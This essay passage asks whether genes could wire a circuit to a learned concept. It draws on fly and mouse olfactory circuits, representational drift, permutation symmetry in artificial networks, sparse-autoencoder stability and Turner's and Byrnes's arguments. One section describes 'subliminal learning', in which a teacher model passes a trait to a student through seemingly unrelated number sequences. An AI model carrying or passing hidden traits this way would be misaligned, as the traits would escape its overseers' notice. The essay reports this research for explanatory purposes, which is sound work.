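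or about 100 million. A fly has roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, so it uses at most one in 50,000 of the possible combinations. Comparing every Kenyon cell on one side of a fly's brain with every one on the same side of another fly's gives 4 million pairs. If all combinations were equally likely, the expected number of pairs with identical inputs would be 0.04. In most cases, then, no Kenyon cell in the second fly would have the same set of inputs as any Kenyon cell in the first. A gene that directed an axon to the cell with one particular set of inputs would usually have nowhere to send it.

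Frechter, Bates and colleagues (2019), in *Functional and anatomical specificity in a higher olfactory centre*, counted and classified the neurons of the lateral horn. The table compares the two areas.

| | Mushroom body (Kenyon cells) | Lateral horn |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons on each side | About 2,000 | About 1,400 |
| Cell types | 7 | More than 165 |
| Average neurons per type | Nearly 300 | 8 or fewer |
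| Inputs | Mostly random | Largely the same for each type |
| Responses to odours | Differ between flies | Similar for each type across flies |

The lateral horn and the mushroom body have similar numbers of neurons, but the lateral horn has far more types. A growing axon that could recognise one type of lateral horn neuron would reach a handful of cells with known responses, whereas one that could recognise a type of Kenyon cell would reach hundreds, with nothing to distinguish those that respond to banana from those that respond to vinegar.

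Neurons in the lateral horn respond to many odours, on average about three times as many as projection neurons do. Frechter and colleagues found that lateral horn neurons are better than projection neurons at sorting odours into chemical categories, probably because each type combines related inputs. Natural selection can shape these combinations because the receptors are the same in every fly.

Researchers needed genetic tools to find this order. An earlier study sampled lateral horn neurons in locusts at random and found that they responded to almost every odour, with no recurring response pattern. Frechter and colleagues used flies genetically modified to label only a few types of neuron, so they could record from the same type in each fly. Like the locust study, the recordings from the mouse cortical amygdala did not separate neurons into fine types. Recording one molecular type at a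 time might reveal more consistent responses there too.

### Training a fly without an odour

*Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in flies similar to the one with light in mice. The researchers gave random sets of projection neurons a channel that opens above about 25°C, so that warming the fly made those neurons fire. The set differed from fly to fly, and usually between the two sides of a fly's brain. The researchers warmed the flies to 30°C for two minutes while giving them electric shocks, then let each fly walk along a strip that was cool at one end and warm at the other.

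Trained flies with about 31 of these neurons on each side spent an average of 98 seconds of the first five minutes in the part above 24°C, compared with 145 seconds for flies that had been through the same warming without shocks. Shocks made no reliable difference to flies without the channel, so the trained flies were probably avoiding the activity of their own neurons rather than warmth. The effect faded after five minutes, and smaller sets of about 15 to 21 neurons were not enough. Which glomeruli the neurons belonged to didn't seem to matter, nor did the innate valence of the odours they normally respond to. The mushroom body can evidently learn an input pattern that no odour has produced.

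The output neurons that receive signals from the Kenyon cells, by contrast, number only about 34 on each side, and researchers can identify most of them individually in every fly. Rihani and Sachse (2022), in *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila*, describe experiments on one type, α2sc, which the fly needs to recall unpleasant odour memories. Its responses to odours differ greatly between flies but are very similar on the left and right sides of the same fly. A mutation that impairs learning reduces the differences between flies but doesn't eliminate them. Genes thus give every fly the same type of output neuron, while experience strongly influences which odours it responds to.

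### How random and how fixed the wiring is

Complete wiring diagrams allow a stricter test of both halves of the contrast. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared a map of all 139,255 neurons in one fly's brain with an earlier, partial map of another's. They could match nearly every neuron in the partial map to one of similar shape in the complete map. But they could not reliably find about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed from the partial map.

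Some of those types probably reflected distinctions that existed in only one fly. Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition of a type as a group of neurons that are each more similar to some neurons in another brain than to any other neuron in their own. Using this definition, they found that the wiring is broadly the same in both flies, with occasional differences in the number of neurons and their connections.

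Development seems to balance total excitation and inhibition in the mushroom body. The amount of excitatory input differed, but its ratio to inhibition stayed the same. Genes could control this ratio with a general rule, without specifying which projection neuron connects to which Kenyon cell.

The inputs to Kenyon cells are not perfectly random, however. Benton reports that projection neurons carrying signals about food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict, so the figure of 0.04 identical pairs is too low. This convergence could make learning about food easier, but it would not give a growing axon a way to find the Kenyon cell that will respond to a particular fruit.

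The innate pathway also varies somewhat between flies. Rihani and Sachse find differences at every stage of the olfactory system, even among flies with the same genes. One glomerulus has between two and four projection neurons, depending on the fly and the side of the brain. Some neurons in the lateral horn seem to receive input from different glomeruli in different flies, although the tracing method may account for part of this. Individual flies also have their own odour preferences, which persist from day to day. These differences are small compared with those among Kenyon cells, and an innate circuit can tolerate them as long as its total input stays on the right side of its threshold.

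### Why random wiring keeps similar odours similar

In a 2018 mathematical model of the piriform cortex by Evan Schaffer and his colleagues, random connections made the codes of similar odours less alike than they had been in the olfactory bulb, but the codes still overlapped. If the codes were unrelated, an animal that had learned about limes could not expect much the same of lemons, which smell similar. Schaffer told the Simons Foundation (2020) that critics of random connectivity in the olfactory system had long argued that it would prevent this kind of generalisation.

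A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 50 types of input, and each cortical neuron receives three of them at random and fires only if all three are active. Lemon activates 20 types. Lime also activates 20, of which 15 are the same. The share of lemon's neurons that also fire for lime is the number of ways to choose three inputs from the 15 shared ones, divided by the number of ways to choose three from lemon's 20:

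C(15, 3) / C(20, 3) = 455 / 1,140 ≈ 0.40

Lemon and lime share 75% of their inputs but only 40% of their neurons. An unrelated odour that also activates 20 types would share about eight of them with lemon by chance, and would activate only 56 / 1,140, or 5%, of lemon's neurons. So a readout that has learned to respond to lemon will respond fairly well to lime and hardly at all to the unrelated odour.

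None of this depends on which three inputs a given neuron receives. With 2,000 neurons, about 116 would fire for lemon, and about 46 of those would also fire for lime. In a second animal, a different 116 would fire for lemon, but about 46 of them would also fire for lime. Both animals would encode lemon as similar to lime, using different neurons. Their codes would have nearly the same representational geometry, as people's responses to pictures do after hyperalignment.

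This works well only with many neurons. With only 100, about six would fire for lemon, and it would be a matter of chance whether none or most of them also fired for lime. Schaffer and colleagues found that telling odours apart and sorting them into categories takes far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex has, but getting different individuals to generalise in the same way may take all of them. This could explain why an area with such simple wiring contains so many neurons.

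For the two animals to agree, each must still have learned its own readout. If the first animal's lemon readout were copied into the second, neuron for neuron, it would connect to about seven of the second animal's 116 lemon neurons, no more than expected by chance.

The model treats the connections as purely random, but in mice they are not. Each side of the brain gets most of its odour signals from the nostril on the same side. Yet a neuron's responses to the same odour in the left and right nostrils are correlated, and a decoder trained on signals from one nostril works very well on signals from the other. Purely random connections can't produce this match, but a simple form of learning that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together can. The two nostrils usually smell the same air, so a mouse's everyday experience can align their codes. Two different mice have no such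 shared experience, so their codes have no way to become aligned.

### Codes that drift

A readout also needs its code to stay the same over time. In 2021, Schoonover and colleagues reported that the code in the piriform cortex changes. They recorded the same neurons in mice for weeks while presenting the same odours. A classifier could tell the odours apart using neural activity from the same day, but one trained on the first day's recordings got steadily worse, and after 32 days it did little better than guessing. The set of neurons that responded to each odour had changed, a process known as *representational drift*, although the mice could distinguish the odours as well as before.

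Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise its code. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped. In this experiment, the code's stability therefore depended more on how familiar the odour was than on how important it was. A later computer model by Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2025) reproduced both the drift and the effect of exposure. In the model, synapse strengths fluctuate randomly from day to day, and learning during repeated exposure to an odour counteracts some of these fluctuations.

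Mice can remember odours for much longer than a month, so something must compensate for the shifting code. The readouts may keep relearning, or other areas may hold the lasting memory. A readout with fixed weights could do neither, so even if its connections happened to suit a mouse's code for lemon today, a month later they would suit that mouse's code hardly better than another mouse's.

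## Why artificial networks trained from different random seeds differ inside

Two animals always differ in their experiences and in the chance details of their early wiring, which makes it hard to tell what wiring alone contributes. Researchers can separate the two in artificial neural networks by training the same design on the same data in the same order and changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the starting weights. The resulting networks do their task about equally well, but a given unit may respond to dogs in one network and to cars in another.

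### Swapping units

An artificial network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the activity of each unit in the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, and often replaces a negative total with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. Two hidden units that started with identical weights would receive identical changes and never take on different roles, so the starting weights are random.

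Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and a hidden layer of three units. One unit responds to a, another to b, and the third to a − b. The table shows two such networks when a is 3 and b is 1. The units have the same three roles in each network, but in a different order.

| | Role in network 1 | Activity | Output weight | Role in network 2 | Activity | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
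| Unit 1 | a | 3 | 2 | a − b | 2 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | b | 1 | 3 | a | 3 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | a − b | 2 | −1 | b | 1 | 3 |

Network 1 outputs (2 × 3) + (3 × 1) − (1 × 2) = 7. Network 2 outputs −(1 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 7. The two networks also agree on every other input. But if network 2 had network 1's output weights, it would output (2 × 2) + (3 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 12. A readout copied from one network to the other therefore gives the wrong answer.

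Three roles can go to three units in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and n roles can go to n units in n! ways. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and for a layer of 4,096 units the number of orderings has over 13,000 digits. This freedom is called *permutation symmetry*. Every ordering produces the same errors, so training can't favour one over another, and the outcome depends on the random starting weights. A unit that responds slightly more to *a* at the beginning tends to become the unit for *a*.

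### A different order or different features

Networks trained from different random seeds can differ in more than the order of their units, so reordering the units may not make them identical. Two networks can also divide the same information differently. One might have a unit for the height of a face and a unit for its width, while the other has a unit for height plus width and a unit for height minus width. Both pairs of units carry the same information, but no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. One network may also detect a feature, such as the texture of fur, that the other has not learned.

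In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to separate these possibilities by training four networks from different random starts to name the objects in photographs. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 58.9%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

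In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network could predict many of the unmatched units in the other fairly well. The sum needed about five units on average in the first layer and two or three in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of units in different networks cover the same range of features but divide it differently. In the deeper layers, even sums of many units predicted poorly, and the team could not explain why. Those layers may contain different information, or the method may have failed to find the right combinations.

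There is also evidence that much of the difference between networks lies in the order of their units. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which networks with the same design but different random seeds turned out to have reached closely related solutions once researchers reordered their units. Researchers can also merge separately trained networks into one that keeps some of the abilities of each.

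### Networks as individuals

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, treated networks trained from different seeds as models of individual brains. They trained ten copies of a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, changing only the seed, and each copy was right 84 to 86% of the time. They then showed each copy 1,000 new pictures and compared the copies' representational geometries, which don't depend on the order of the units.

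The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but in the last layer, one copy's distances explained an average of only 44% of the variance in another's. Networks trained on entirely separate pictures of the same categories disagreed about as much. The size of the effect depends on the network and the measure. Another design trained on the same pictures reached 71%, and a larger network trained on more than a million photographs fell to 62% in one of its later layers. Using straight-line distances instead of correlations raised the 44% to 74%.

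The copies arranged the categories in much the same way and differed mostly in how they arranged the pictures within each category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the patterns for all the pictures in each category and compared only the distances between these averages, agreement rose to 88%. People also tend to agree more about broad similarities than about similar-looking objects.

The networks differ partly because of their task. They were scored only on telling categories apart, so how they arranged the pictures within a category didn't affect their score. People also have to tell individuals apart, such as a sister from a brother, which could make their codes for individuals more alike across brains than these networks suggest. Agreement between networks rose from 44% to 65% when the researchers added a constraint, randomly switching off 60% of the units at each training step, which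 forces a network to rely less on any one unit.

It is unclear whether networks vary as much as brains do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares how strongly two systems' activity favours one answer over another for each picture. By this measure, networks trained on the same data were not significantly more alike than two monkeys were. Earlier studies, which compared mistakes, found that networks were much more consistent with one another than people are.

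### Neurons that recur in language models

A small minority of neurons in language models do recur across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each trained from a different seed. They recorded each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found its closest match in each of the other four copies. They subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would reach. In the medium-sized version, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an average correlation above 0.5 after this correction. The share was about 4% in the small version and 1% in a model from another family. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would count more neurons.

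The recurring neurons often have an obvious role. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another in medical texts, and others for words that begin with a certain letter. The recurring neurons also seem to matter more than most. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five copies, reports that removing them makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. It also reports that they appear early in training and that over 80% of them still recur at later stages.

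"Recurring" here means that some neuron in the other copy behaves the same way, wherever it is. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best match is usually at a similar depth, so a neuron's layer is somewhat predictable, but its place within the layer is as arbitrary as in the network with three units. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar contrast on a larger scale. Four seeds of a small model produced very similar overall maps of how the model handles different kinds of text, but one cluster, related to spacing, separated from the rest in only two of the four.

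### Splitting activity into features

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so single neurons may be the wrong place to look for agreement. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that splits the activity of many neurons into features that are easier to interpret. It is itself a small network, and it rewrites each activity pattern h as a sum

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + zₙeₙ + b

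where b is a constant pattern, each e is the pattern of activity for one feature and each z is how strongly that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the z values are zero at any one time.

The features these tools find depend partly on the random seed, although many researchers hoped the tools would find the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and an algorithm found the best overall pairing between the two sets, so the order of the features did not matter. Only 42% of the features had a close counterpart. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about 50 times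 as many weights, the share was 30%. Even across nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

These figures show that a single network's activity can be split into sensible features in more than one way. They don't measure how much two language models differ, because both autoencoders in each pair analysed the same model.

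Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to rare fragments of words or to punctuation.

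As a group, the unstable features covered much the same range of activity patterns in every autoencoder, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered these almost perfectly every time. The other twenty all lay in one plane, like arrows drawn on a sheet of paper. The autoencoders recovered the plane but represented it with different arrows, and a given arrow reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a face can be described by its height and width or by their sum and difference.

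More training doesn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder was far more consistent, with 81% of features stable and almost none unstable, but it captured less of the variation in the model's activity (83% rather than 89%). Consistency between seeds therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Two features can point in the same direction without having the same effect on the network's output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends removing each one and comparing the effects.

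### Do all good networks converge?

The networks' geometries may be more alike than their units. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which states that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that this happens because few solutions work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

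Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did best on a range of tests were also the most alike. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly. For its caption, they listed the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that appear on both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain. They also accept that two networks can't fully converge if their data contain different information. For example, a picture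 can't express a belief in freedom of speech, but a sentence can.

Critics soon questioned the measurements. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data had in common. Koepke's team also repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the smaller collection, the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. In the larger one, a vision network can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not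 fine distinctions, whereas networks that learn from the same kind of data share much more.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks with more units per layer look more alike by chance, and those with more layers offer more chances of finding a good match. The researchers estimated this inflation by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then corrected for it. For one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but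 not in the distances between those things.

Whether networks converge overall is still in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match across many layers.

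Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Mehrer and colleagues' image networks were most similar after the first pass through the training data and became less similar as they improved. But they also cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues in which trained image networks were more alike than untrained ones, so the effect of training seems to vary with the network and the measure.

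The outcome of this dispute matters less for a hardwired pointer than it might seem, because a network and a copy of it with its units shuffled would get a perfect score on all these measures.

### When networks share a starting point

Language models that begin with the same weights, by contrast, can pass traits to each other through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for a certain animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model that started from the same weights and was trained on these numbers became fond of the same animal. The trait largely failed to pass between models that started from different weights.

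Permutation symmetry suggests an explanation. If the teacher is a slightly altered version of the student, each unit has the same role in both, and training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers pushes its weights towards the same alteration. If the student started from different random weights, other units have those roles, so the weight changes that reproduce the numbers won't necessarily produce the fondness.

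However, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by restricting how the weights can change. The effect was strongest at intermediate levels of restriction and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. It is also not very precise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may also shift towards traits related to the teacher's. If transmission often fails between models with the same starting weights, its failure between unrelated models is weaker evidence that it depends on a shared start.

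Even identical twins do not share a starting point in this sense, because their genes don't set the strength of every synapse.

### Where the analogy with brains fails

Units in an ordinary artificial layer have no location, and there is no penalty for connecting any two of them, so swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. In a brain, neurons have locations, and long axons take up space and use energy. The eyes and ears also send their signals to the same parts of the brain in everyone, and molecular gradients mark out positions before learning begins.

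These constraints can remove much of the symmetry. Suppose the three units in the earlier example lie in a row, and the unit for a − b has to exchange signals with the other two. The wiring is shortest when that unit is in the middle, which leaves two of the six orderings, which are mirror images. If the signal for a also arrives from the left, only one of these keeps the wiring shortest.

In 2022, Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut arranged the units of an artificial network on a simulated sheet of cortex and penalised long connections while the network learned to recognise faces, objects and scenes. Units that responded most to the same category formed patches, although the design did not include a face region. Penalising long connections can therefore explain why category regions form, but it can't fully determine where. A square sheet can be turned or flipped into eight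 positions without changing the distance between any two units, so a patch could form in one corner with one seed and in the opposite corner with another. The brain's map of the visual field, which exists at birth, removes this ambiguity. This fits the finding that monkeys trained on the same sets of symbols developed patches for them in roughly the same order along the cortex.

The networks in most of these studies were trained on identical data, while no two people have the same experiences, so codes could differ more between people than between networks. But a brain has to do many more tasks than a network trained to sort pictures into ten categories. If Huh and colleagues are right that few solutions work for many tasks at once, the geometries of people's codes could be more alike than those of small networks.

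The analogy works better at the scale of single neurons. Two neighbouring neurons of the same type are almost the same distance from everything they connect to and carry much the same molecular labels, so swapping their roles would require almost no extra wiring. A vast number of such swaps would leave a face region in its usual place and working as well as before, but would change which neurons fire for the sister.

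## The argument that a genome cannot point to a learned concept

Genes would have to set the connections of a hardwired pointer to a learned concept before anyone could know which neurons the pointer should reach. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner compared genes with engineers and concluded from this that genes can't build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, family or most other learned concepts.

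### The steps of the argument

Suppose engineers want to build an AI that cares about trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is. Before training begins, they want to write a program that will read the network's activity and count the trees it believes exist. They probably can't, because nobody knows which parts of the network will encode trees, or how. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle, since a genome is also complete before the brain has learned anything. The argument has five premises:

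1. People learn concepts such as "death" and "my sister" during their lives and store them largely in the cortex.
2. Genes specify connections without any information about what a particular person will learn.
3. The neurons that will stand for a concept differ from person to person, in ways that genes don't control.
4. A circuit that detects the concept needs connections that match those neurons.
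5. Genes have no other workable way to find the concept once the brain has learned it.

If all five premises are true, genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks of a given learned concept and stays quiet otherwise. Turner considers the fifth probable but not certain. He accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain, including its concepts, and denies only that they can build a dedicated detector for any one learned concept.

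Turner's list of things that genes can't detect includes whether a person is thinking about their family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or falling for a scam. It also includes whether someone else has higher status, and whether a situation is real or fictional. He had previously assumed that genes could act on such thoughts directly, for example by rewarding the thought of helping a friend.

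He thinks genes can specify connections to direct sensory signals because these signals arrive at predictable places. His example is a detector for cute faces, connected to the neurons that carry signals out of the eye. The fly's detector for approaching predators and the mouse's avoidance of fox odour both fit this pattern. A face detector would be harder to build because the image of a face changes size and position on the retina, but its inputs would be in the same place in everyone.

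Turner concludes that at least one of three possibilities must be true. Genes may have solved the problem in a way that engineers could copy for AI, they may have solved it in a way that engineers couldn't copy, or they may be unable to directly reach the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts. He favours the third. More than one could be true, since genes might reach a few concepts but not the rest.

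He first gave a chance of under 4% that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that genes can access "several interesting mental events". In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of an argument from the 1950s. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking in chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that the word doesn't explain how a behaviour develops, and that pecking grows out of movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is a weak reason to lower the estimate, because a circuit that needs activity to develop can still work before the animal has learned its task.

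### The learning and steering subsystems

Turner's argument draws on the work of Steve Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose theory Asterisk describes. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which produce innate reactions and drives such as hunger. These circuits also send the learning subsystem signals about what to learn.

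Byrnes hypothesizes that the learning subsystem *learns from scratch*, meaning that its output is at first no more helpful to the animal than random output and becomes useful only through learning. An artificial network with random starting weights and a blank memory stick also learn from scratch in this sense.

Byrnes accepts that genes set the cortex's large-scale wiring, the rules by which its connections change and how fast each part learns at each age, so he is not claiming that the cortex is a blank slate. Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour that most people would call innate. In his made-up example, a bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one, and the learning subsystem finds the song by trial and error. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the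 more fights it wins, but this requires little more than a running count.

For evidence from newborns, Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who conclude that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. He warns that such evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. He also argues that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, though it handles tasks as different as vision and language. A single learning method that receives different inputs could explain this.

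Another argument is that if inputs are mixed at random, as in the fly's Kenyon cells, nothing downstream can use the mixture without learning. Byrnes thinks something similar happens in the cerebellum, where about 50 billion small neurons seem to do the mixing. But he says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for others to check.

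Neuroscientists rarely discuss the question in these terms, and Byrnes isn't sure how many would agree with him. He says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees, at least about the cortex, and he expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to disagree.

The monkeys raised without seeing faces had no face patches, which supports the hypothesis. The cortical amygdala is harder to reconcile with it, because it drives untrained mice away from fox odour. Byrnes counts part of the amygdala as cortex and says that all of the cortex learns from scratch, but he allows for small exceptions, and this may be one.

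Turner notes that if the cortex learned entirely from scratch, the genome couldn't point to learned concepts, but his argument doesn't require that much. Even if the cortex had many ready-made circuits at birth, none would represent a particular person's sister.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls the resulting difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. In his account, everything a person knows is a vast set of unlabelled patterns. When someone insults you, a certain pattern of neurons becomes active in the cortex, and this has to trigger an innate reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But nothing about those neurons indicates that they represent an insult.

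Turner and Byrnes agree that genes can't simply connect the right neurons. Turner argues that many human values and biases must therefore have another origin. Byrnes reasons that people do react to insults, so the brain must get around the problem somehow, and he tries to work out how. His answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts with crude innate detectors in the steering subsystem, and learned connections then extend their reach. A spider detector of this kind might also respond to centipedes and miss an odd-looking spider that stayed still. Byrnes is very confident about this part of his account but calls his explanations of particular social instincts speculative.

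### Why storage is not the obstacle

The genome has ample room for a connection to one concept, as a short calculation confirms. According to Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the cortex has about 16 billion. Singling out one of them takes

log₂(16 billion) ≈ 34 bits

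or as much information as 17 nucleotides can hold. Herculano-Houzel also cites a higher estimate of 21 to 26 billion cortical neurons, which would raise the figure only to between 34 and 35 bits. Even a list of 1,000 neurons would need just 34,000 bits, less than a thousandth of 1% of the genome's capacity.

No single list of neurons would be right for everyone. Suppose a woman's genome listed the positions of 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, all of which happened to fire for her sister. Her daughter inherits the list and also has a sister. In the daughter's brain, the neurons at those positions are no more likely to fire for her own sister than for her brother or a neighbour.

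This is also why evolution's many attempts don't help much. Natural selection can improve a connection only if it tends to work again in the next generation, and this one would not. The right list for the daughter doesn't exist at conception, because it depends on whom she later meets and on chance events as her brain develops.

### How well the premises hold at each scale

The most important premise is that the neurons for a concept differ between people in ways genes don't control. How well it holds depends on the scale at which brains are compared.

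| Scale | What people have in common | How they differ | Is the address unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | Face, place and language regions are in roughly the same places | The best single point for the main right face region misses it in 36% of people | Only partly |
| Fine patterns | About ten broad dimensions match when the brains' folds are aligned | More than a hundred match only after a rotation fitted to each person | Mostly |
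| Single neurons | Parahippocampal neurons tend to respond to scenes | Neighbouring hippocampal neurons respond to unrelated people and places | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |

Turner supports the premise by pointing out, correctly, that even the broad area for language varies from person to person. This is weak support, because a growing axon could still reach the language network in most people.

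In a later, more careful discussion, Byrnes says he thinks most people probably store their concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but in different neurons. The evidence from category regions suggests that the location varies by more than a millimetre. Byrnes adds that some cultures may have two concepts where others have one, and that young children may have no concept of death at all.

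A reader of Turner's post suggested how a learned concept's address might be predictable from genes. If everyone's concepts have the same distances from one another, their positions are fixed except for a rotation, and the codes for simple sensations, which form in predictable places, could fix the rotation too. But the reader treated distances between activity patterns as distances across the brain. As the two-neuron example showed, different codes can have the same similarities between concepts. Even if neurons in the first visual area have fixed roles, two neurons in the hippocampus can exchange theirs without changing any distance between patterns.

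The other premises are sounder, with some qualifications. People learn who their sister is, and the genome can't contain information about her. But genes stay active throughout life, and synapses keep forming and changing long after birth. New connections could therefore form after a concept is learned, but something would have to specify which neurons they should join.

The premise about matching sets a high standard, and a circuit could be useful without meeting it. A detector that responded somewhat more often to a relative than to a stranger might still give an animal an advantage. A fixed connection could plausibly be that accurate for broad categories such as faces, but the single-neuron recordings give no reason to expect it to do better than chance for one individual.

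### The argument from blindness

Turner considers whether concepts form at predictable positions relative to one another, with simple shapes in one area and people in another. He rejects this because people blind from birth develop "dramatically different functional areas", from which he infers that their concept of a person must be in a quite different place from that of sighted people. A circuit that checked the usual place would fail in people blind from birth, yet they still care about others. So either the circuit doesn't exist or it isn't an important reason why people care about each other.

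Brain scans partly contradict the first step, since blind people can have a face region in the usual place and a largely normal layout of categories on the underside of the brain. Their early visual areas change a great deal, but this doesn't show that knowledge about people has moved. The scans also don't show where the code for a particular person is, because they measure responses to categories such as faces.

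The reasoning also assumes that the circuit would be the only cause of caring about others. If the circuit failed in blind people, they might still come to care about others through voice or touch, so its failure in that group would not rule it out.

Without the blindness argument, Turner can't rule out a fixed connection to the general area that responds to faces or people. Losing that argument barely weakens the case against a pointer to one individual, which depends on how differently neurons respond within an area. The minority of people who process language mainly in the right hemisphere are a better example of how position varies.

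### Heritable values and evolved instincts

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller attacked the argument in a critique of shard theory, a theory of how people form values. Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, and it builds on the claim that genes can't point to learned concepts.

Miller objected that genes never need to "scan" a finished brain. They build hearts, spines and retinas without reading the finished organ, and a new variant that builds a slightly better organ spreads. Miller argued that Turner's reasoning implies every complex adaptation is impossible.

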